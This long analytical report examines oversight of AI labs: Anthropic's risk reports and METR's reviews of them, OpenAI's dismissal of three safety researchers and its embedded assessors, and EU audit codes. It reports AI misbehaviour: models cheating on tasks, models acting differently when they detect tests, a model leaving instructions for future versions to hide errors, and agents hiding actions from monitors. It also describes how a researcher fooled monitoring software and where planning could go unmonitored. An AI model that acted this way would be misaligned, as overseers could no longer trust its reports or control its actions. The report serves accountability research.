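Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff with expertise in each risk assess it and draft the report. They must cover every model that was publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. They must also cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic decides that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

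The drafters ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic can go ahead with its plans to develop or release models.

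Executives must send the report, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints part of the board. They don't have to do this until they have made their decisions, so directors normally learn of them afterwards. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway. Anthropic would need this argument mainly if it thought the overall risk was high, which gives executives some reason to prefer a rating of "low".

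Any outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic must commission an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is on course to double the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". Anthropic didn't think its models had reached that bar in February, so it went beyond the rule when it had METR review its work that spring.

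### The internal reviewers

Anthropic's main internal reviewers have been its Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic first tried this arrangement with a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), and both the team and METR reviewed the report. The drafters largely agreed with the two reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and they thought more time would have resolved some disagreements. Anthropic published the report and both reviews so readers could see where the reviewers and drafters differed.

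The team can read the passages that Anthropic removes from the public versions, and Anthropic asks it whether each removal is appropriate. Many other employees can read them too. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but it now promises the text to at least 200 people. Anthropic said it was growing and that some facts were sensitive enough to need tighter limits. Two hundred readers can still catch many errors, but they may not have access to the logs and test results behind the report.

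The table compares the internal reviewers and METR with the professional conditions of independence.

| Condition | Internal reviewers | METR, in its 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate from the board | The policy requires internal comments but names no team | None from the board; METR worked under an agreement with the company |
| Reporting line | The policy gives none; comments go to the two executives, then to the board and the Trust | Outside the company |
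| Control over appointment and removal | The policy gives the board no role | Since late April 2026, the Trust must approve external reviewers |
| Access | The full report | Some full text, supporting documents and answers to questions |
| Freedom to report | No stated duty to tell the board about refused access | Anthropic could veto publication |

The internal reviewers' comments reach the board even if the executives disagree with them, which is a strength. But the policy doesn't specify whom the reviewers answer to, and it doesn't prevent an executive from reassigning a troublesome reviewer. It bars external reviewers, but not internal ones, from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The internal reviewers are well informed, but they don't qualify as internal auditors under the IIA's standards.

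In August, Anthropic also included a review of the report by Claude, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A model has an obvious conflict of interest when it reviews an argument that models like itself are safe. Still, thezvi notes that Claude raised one of his own worries, that a developer who knows which tests it will use may end up shaping the model to pass them.

### What METR received

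METR published two reviews in spring 2026, both concerning Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable public model. The first, released on 12 March, covered Anthropic's report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a flaw in code or corrupting the next model's training data (METR, 2026). The second, released on 8 May, covered the section of the February risk report on whether the model could automate research (METR, 2026).

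According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

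Anthropic's answers to METR's questions were more useful. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had checked these by hand and found they looked no worse than the rest. This and other details led METR to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that its experiments with a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena had methodological problems, and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability at sabotage. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

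METR worked from documents and correspondence. It didn't describe any search of Anthropic's systems, so it would have had trouble finding out if an answer from Anthropic was wrong.

Anthropic could also require METR to remove sensitive information, and it had a general right to veto publication. METR reworded one minor point in the first review and removed nothing from the second. METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. It wants to remove the veto in future. The July policy promises external reviewers that they may publish whatever they like, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they keep confidential information secret. A general veto would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

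### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had examined eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and METR agreed or mostly agreed that each contributed little risk.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about whether the company would have noticed if the model had dangerous goals. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better. METR thought Anthropic hadn't studied closely enough how often this happened or how much it changed the results.

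METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and was concerned about cheating. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its equipment and its method of detecting cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. None of this was close to catastrophic, but an assessment that misses small misbehaviour might also miss something worse. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

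METR added that it would have been less confident in the main conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence looks weaker now, because some intrusions by Anthropic's models that year went unnoticed for months. There is also no such evidence for a model that the company never releases. The August report covers one such model, "Model 2", which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than the released Mythos 5. Anyone reviewing the case for Model 2 would have to rely almost entirely on evidence from inside Anthropic.

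### A survey of 16 employees

In the section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing the work of its researchers. The model had become too good for most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five about their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

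This was not quite true. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so only 15 people had said no, some of them after a conversation. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR found the error only because Anthropic answered its questions candidly.

A more serious flaw in the questionnaire was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". Fifteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 15 who thought there was a 1% chance. The wording may also have nudged staff towards low answers, since a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers. METR had no reason to think anybody had pressed them hard to change their minds, but it saw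 only summaries of the conversations. An internal auditor could have read the original messages and spoken to the five employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also objects to the reasoning. Even if a model can't fully replace researchers, it might run all the experiments while people choose the research direction, and that alone could speed up AI progress enormously.

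METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. It agreed with the claim anyway, because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. An auditor would still want Anthropic to fix the argument, since the company could use the same kind of survey to clear a more dangerous model.

### What changed after METR's reviews

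METR sent Anthropic a draft of the sabotage review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the dropped objections was that Anthropic considered misalignment arising mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, when other stages of training could also cause it. METR kept its objections about test awareness and hidden goals, and the overall risk rating stayed the same.

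METR expected Anthropic to correct the section on automated research by making clear that one employee had never directly answered the question and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR wrote its updated reviews before Anthropic had published the revised reports, so the reviews don't prove that the public versions include the expected changes.

METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor far more of its staff's use of Claude Code, an agentic programming tool. At the time, monitoring covered about 10% of this use. If sessions are checked at random at that rate and a model misbehaves in ten of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten gets checked (1 − 0.9^10). By August, according to thezvi, one of Anthropic's monitors covered all traffic from the most common agent software instead of a sample. METR's advice may have contributed to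 this change, or Anthropic may have already been planning it.

### Filters that weren't running

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In those sections, Anthropic described classifiers as the main protection for its stronger models. These are programs that block a model from helping someone build such a weapon.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report. The classifiers were therefore not running on that traffic in February, when the company listed them among its protections and rated the risk from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible". According to thezvi, Anthropic has since changed a February rating from "very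 low" to "low". He cites a passage in the August report's section on these weapons.

Contractors may be less likely than the public to want a biological weapon, so the gap may have caused little danger. But a reviewer can't find this sort of fault by reading a report, even an unredacted one. An internal auditor could have found it by comparing the list of systems that used the model with the list of systems that had classifiers, or by sending a harmless test request through a contractor's account to see whether the classifier blocked it.

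The August report contains other embarrassing admissions, including that agents once had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Thezvi had been sceptical of the risk reports, but changed his mind partly because Anthropic volunteered so much. But he found several of Anthropic's arguments for low risk weaker than he expected, and leans towards calling the misalignment risk "medium".

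### The Trust's new powers

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.2 of its policy, which gave the Trust more ways to check these reports. The Trust can now request an external review of all or part of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The review can be public or private. Anthropic also has to brief the trustees regularly.

The power to approve reviewers is valuable because executives might otherwise choose one likely to be lenient. But like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees learn about risks mostly from the company itself. If a briefing in early 2026 had repeated the February report, they would have heard that the classifiers were working.

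Thezvi says the Trust did not request an external review of the August report but should next time. The trustees had held this power for less than four months, so the fact that they hadn't used it yet is weak evidence that they never will.

In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic clarified that different reviewers can examine different sections, as long as somebody examines each one. This makes it easier to find experts, but it could mean that no outsider reads the whole report. A reviewer of the misalignment section might rely on the company's security controls without knowing that another reviewer had found them weak. The Trust could avoid this by insisting that at least one reviewer read everything.

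### Whether stockholders can override the Trust

The Trust's power over the board is the best evidence that it is a real check. Anthropic said when it introduced the Trust in 2023 that the trustees would choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. A board majority can replace the chief executive, a much stronger power than requesting a review. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the public interest against stockholders' profits.

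In the same 2023 announcement, however, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders, whose size it did not give, could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics argue that this makes the Trust a weak check, since investors could remove its powers in the kind of dispute it was created for. Trustees who expected to lose such a vote might also avoid the dispute.

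How serious this is depends on who holds the votes and how many they need. Under a hypothetical threshold of 85%, any group with more than 15% of the votes could block an override of the Trust. If the threshold were two-thirds, the group would need more than a third. An attempt to override the Trust would also embarrass a company that presents it as a safeguard, though that might not deter investors with a lot of money at stake.

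The Trust's powers over risk reports are easier to remove, because they come from the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees can object but have no veto. If the Trust appointed most of the directors, they may be reluctant to weaken it, but they don't have to vote as the trustees wish.

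### Reporting a breach of the policy

Staff who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly.

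Anthropic gave staff an updated reporting policy in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added ways to report a breach and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help an engineer who has noticed something odd but doesn't want to accuse anyone yet.

If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The main policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who shares the final decision on every risk report. An employee who thought Amodei had ignored evidence might have to tell somebody who works for him. The board would eventually learn of the matter from the quarterly updates, but executives would presumably write them. A chief audit executive who received the original complaints could close this gap.

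The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a risk report badly understates a danger may have no breach to report if the drafters followed every step of the procedure. Her best route would be to send comments during the internal review, since those go to the board. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

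Anthropic also checks its own compliance, and about once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. In 2024, it disclosed several lapses it had found itself. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but a board should look carefully when a company misses a deadline and then relaxes it.

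### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. It had already tried something similar. In June, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

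However, the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read those notes, as they can often read a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to carry out similar attacks undetected. That conclusion depends on the monitors reading the planning as well as the attack. Thezvi understands the August report to mean that Anthropic doesn't monitor steps in which a model uses no tools, so a model might be able to do some of its planning unobserved.

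During the visit, the researcher tried to defeat a control instead of asking Anthropic how well it worked, which produced a kind of evidence that METR's two document reviews could not. A standing right to look for unknown problems would also go further than METR's investigation of the known intrusions.

The July version of the policy predates Amodei's pledge and gives embedded evaluators no such right. To judge how Anthropic carries out the pledge, its board could ask who chooses the evaluators, whether they can search systems without a manager's permission, and whether they can take a finding straight to the directors. The board should also ask whether Anthropic can veto what the evaluators publish, as it could with METR's reviews that spring.

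## OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers and its embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge by saying it was "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" and promising that OpenAI would do the same. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers less than three weeks later. One of them had been a point of contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In November, the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, on terms that let them see much less than an employee can.

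### A leak and three dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Model designs are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Written reasoning had helped investigators reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

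OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it. Some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

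OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. On 1 October, it said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports. Its research leaders gave a longer statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They said the three had violated clear policies and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in public. They also said that raising safety concerns had played no part in the dismissals and that OpenAI had never dismissed anybody for raising such concerns.

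Korbak, Wang and Balesni had set out their side the day before in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the story and say it damaged their efforts to get labs to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people can't monitor. They believe they acted within their roles and the company's norms at the time.

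Korbak and Balesni describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, but says he first removed company secrets and had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with him.

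Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and by her account the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. On her phone, the executive's messages appeared mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company objected to. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

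### What would settle the dispute

Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less harshly against people who weren't pressing it to let outsiders in. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raised the same possibility, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of either case with how it treated other staff.

OpenAI tolerates a good deal of dissent. The letter says 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Balesni wrote publicly on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote the next day that he was glad to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. This makes it less likely that the company dismissed the three just for their opinions. But they mostly describe being penalized for working closely with outsiders and for opposing a particular kind of model design.

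They also disagree with OpenAI about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The three say the company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. A company can have a clear general policy on secrets but no clear policy on what its contact person may tell an outside investigator. A dated copy of the rules and any authorisation Balesni received would show how much of the dispute is due to such a gap.

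The deleted messages make Korbak's case harder to resolve. He calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation from anyone who steals a phone. But once a chat is deleted, nobody can use it to check whether he kept to the rules. An auditor would want staff to speak to outside investigators on a channel whose records neither side can erase. Wang's case should be easier to resolve, since the IT department's records ought to show when she asked it to remove her access.

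OpenAI's own security staff ran the investigation. Before that, Korbak had argued inside the company that METR wasn't getting enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. That disagreement is a good reason for somebody outside management to review the file, though it isn't evidence that the dismissal was a reprisal. The Safety and Security Committee could have requested such a review when it received the letter. Nobody independent seems to have published a finding by late November.

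### What auditors lose when staff are unsure of the rules

Auditors learn much of what they know by talking to people. At WorldCom, a colleague in the IT department reportedly gave Cooper's team access to the journal entries. An engineer can tell an auditor which log to open, even though her word is rarely proof, since she may misremember or be repeating what someone else told her.

Suppose five engineers know that a monitor has stopped working, and each would mention it to an assessor with probability 0.3. The assessor then has an 83% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7^5). If a colleague's dismissal cuts that probability to 0.05 for each engineer, the chance falls to 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the engineers decide independently. The same news would probably frighten all five, so the real chance could be lower.

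A vague rule may discourage staff from talking to METR more than a strict one would. If OpenAI told staff they could discuss anything with METR except model designs, as long as they used a recorded channel, an engineer would know that she could discuss the broken monitor. An engineer who knows only that a colleague lost his job over how he communicated with METR may decide to say nothing.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This evidence is weak because it comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has published a survey of those who stayed. The fear is still plausible, and OpenAI could reduce it without conceding anything about the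 dismissals. The three asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In their statement of 9 October, the research leaders replied that many researchers already did so productively, but set out no rules.

### What the four assessors examine

OpenAI had tried embedding outsiders before. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. An outsider with only a published report would probably not have found it.

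On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR were already familiar with OpenAI's models. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal computations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the four organisations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

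| Assessor | Question | Length or limit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly undermine their developers' controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reasoning traces, flagged behaviour, approved staff |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | One training run in the first phase | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
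| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training, and what needs fixing? | Publishes findings as the work goes on | Models' internal workings, which it studies with its own software |

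Apollo's work is closest to an audit in form, because it tries to find out whether specific claims by OpenAI are true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026, cited earlier as thezvi) quotes the four claims, which are that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. The first claim already looks doubtful for at least one model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users.

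METR has the most freedom within its subject. It sets its own priorities for the chosen training run and can design its own searches and experiments. Access to training matters because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack learned during training to improvise ways to communicate. Outsiders who tested only the finished model would have been too late to see that habit form. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitors.

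### The terms

Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest names. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such a list has legitimate purposes, such as protecting trade secrets. METR also works inside Anthropic, for example, and an engineer who isn't used to guarding trade secrets could reveal one to a visiting assessor. But if OpenAI had approved only one of the five engineers in the earlier example, the assessor's chance of hearing about the broken monitor would be 30%, even if none of the engineers was afraid.

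None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. Messages show what staff knew at the time, which they may not remember or be willing to repeat in an interview. Without those messages, an assessor would struggle to find out why nobody at OpenAI acted on the agents' message board in May. Slack also holds personal matters and product plans, so a lab might reasonably run searches for the assessors instead of giving them full access.

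Apollo also cannot easily publish what staff tell it. It must either get a formal attestation from OpenAI, which in effect confirms the information, or establish the fact independently. An attestation is useful because it makes the company stand behind a statement that one engineer might have got wrong. But the company under review then decides whether to confirm evidence against itself. If it declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not be able to tell whether it was trivial.

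OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do either merely because the material is unfavourable. This rule is good but hard to enforce, since almost everything about how a lab trains a model is arguably intellectual property. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions to their summer review. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

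Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter limit on publication. Transluce controls what its report says, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce had been assessing that model under these terms, it couldn't have published its results, and the public would have had to learn about the model from someone else.

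However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because most of what the committee hears comes from executives and the teams under them. Transluce must first raise any disagreement about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the disagreement to executives and the committee, or approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is much the same disclosure an internal auditor would have to make to the board.

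The agreements deal with conflicts of interest unevenly. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It needs some power to reject people on security grounds, but a company that screens its own assessors for conflicts of interest could also exclude its better-informed critics. METR has since hired Greenblatt, who has already spent days reading transcripts from OpenAI's agents. If METR's agreement has a similar clause, OpenAI could keep Greenblatt out.

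Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test methods meant to stop models from scheming. That gives it useful experience, but it may have to assess training methods that it helped to study. Goodfire is harder to regard as an independent assessor. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to please OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

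### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. An ordinary OpenAI researcher can speak to a colleague without the company first having to approve that colleague. Von Arx adds that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. Korbak calls Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

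Mowshowitz is more positive. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and useful investigations without being forced to, but he agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

Apollo has accepted less access than it asked for. In September it argued for access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. Apollo now describes its pilot as an ambitious first step, and presumably judged that accepting some access now was the best way to get more later. That is a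 sensible bet as long as Apollo can refuse a second round on the same terms.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting a company statement about things they learn informally. Its assurance lead, Lama Ahmad, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

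No settled standard exists for embedded assessors, but Brundage and colleagues had described levels of access in January, and Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI could also have followed Anthropic, which in October told its staff to share information with METR unless it fell into certain categories, such as model designs. OpenAI instead bars staff from talking to Apollo unless the company has approved them. A lab can protect the same secrets under either rule, but under Anthropic's, an engineer with an ordinary worry doesn't need permission to raise it.

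Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that involves broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

### An engineer with a worry

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on OpenAI's infrastructure team notices that the company's monitors don't cover one group of internal jobs, and that an unreleased model has been running there for a month. She isn't on the approved list. She meets one of Apollo's assessors in the corridor and says she is worried about the monitoring.

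When an employee approaches the assessor, the assessor has to stop her and involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Somebody at the company then knows that she approached an outsider, and perhaps what about. If she had known this beforehand, she might well not have approached the assessor. The assessor's report then couldn't mention a refused interview, because the assessor would never have asked for one.

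If OpenAI allows the conversation, she can explain what she saw. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds its own proof. Proof might be easy to get, since the assessor could compare the list of running jobs with the monitor's records and look for jobs missing from the records. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If the unmonitored model isn't among them, Apollo would have to ask for more records, and OpenAI could decline on security grounds.

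If OpenAI refuses to let them talk, Apollo can still say publicly that it worked under such restrictions. The assessor also knows roughly where to look, and may find the gap in records that Apollo already has. The engineer could also use the company's hotline, write to the Safety and Security Committee or ask an approved colleague to raise the matter, though each of these would be harder for her than finishing a conversation she has already started.

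An internal auditor could hear her out without anybody's permission. The auditor could request the job list under the audit charter, check it against the monitor's records and report the gap to the board without naming her. If the records confirmed what she said, neither her testimony nor her identity would matter much any longer.

OpenAI could make the present terms safer for her without letting assessors talk to whomever they like. It could have assessors report unexpected approaches to a member of the committee instead of to management. Apollo could also use its right to suggest candidates to request interviews with every member of the infrastructure team near the start of its four months, so that her tip wouldn't stand out.

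### Which audit work the assessors do

The assessors do some of internal audit's most difficult work. They test whether controls catch what they should, using transcripts, checkpoints and monitoring records as well as managers' accounts. They have technical skills that an ordinary audit team would struggle to recruit. Apollo and Transluce can also say publicly what they couldn't examine.

But OpenAI chose the subjects of all four assessments. They cover how models behave and how well the company detects misbehaviour, which are good subjects after the summer of 2026. None covers whether executives told the board about an incident, whether staff followed the safety framework before a release, or who could access an unreleased model. With internal audit, the board would have the final say on the subjects.

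The events of that summer suggest roughly what the assessors might catch and miss. METR's team, reading transcripts from a large training run, would have had a good chance of noticing agents that left messages for one another. It would have been much less likely to learn that on-call staff had seen the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, because incident response isn't part of its task. None of the four assessments would have covered OpenAI's delay of at least four weeks in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

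Nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for combining the four sets of findings either. Apollo might learn that a model sometimes hides its intentions, while METR learns that the monitors miss certain jobs, and each finding would make the other more serious. The Safety and Security Committee could compare them if it received every report in full, as it will receive Transluce's, and had somebody with the time to read them together.

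The assessments are also temporary. Transluce leaves after six weeks and Apollo after four months, perhaps before any repairs fall due. By the time METR and Redwood published their summary in October, OpenAI had told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. An internal auditor with the 61-page report could have asked an engineer to test the fixes by trying the same tricks again.

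## Laws, codes and listing rules on internal audit at AI labs

A European code of practice from 2025 and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 come closest to calling for internal audit at AI labs, but both are voluntary. California and New York have binding laws on frontier AI, but these mainly cover published policies, risk summaries and incident reports. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) does require its listed companies to have internal audit, under a rule that long predates concern about AI models.

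### The four roles in the EU code

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the code's three parts, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risks.

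It separates four roles, which correspond closely to the three lines model plus the board. Executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work on risk. Somebody else provides assurance that this work is adequate, and a board committee or similar independent body oversees all of it.

Under the code, a company can give the assurance role to a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a "relevant sub-committee". An internal audit function "or equivalent" should support whoever holds the role, along with outside assurance where appropriate. The code also lists internal auditors among the people who may have responsibilities "if available". A lab could therefore probably satisfy the code with a board sub-committee and a few consultants, without setting up an audit department.

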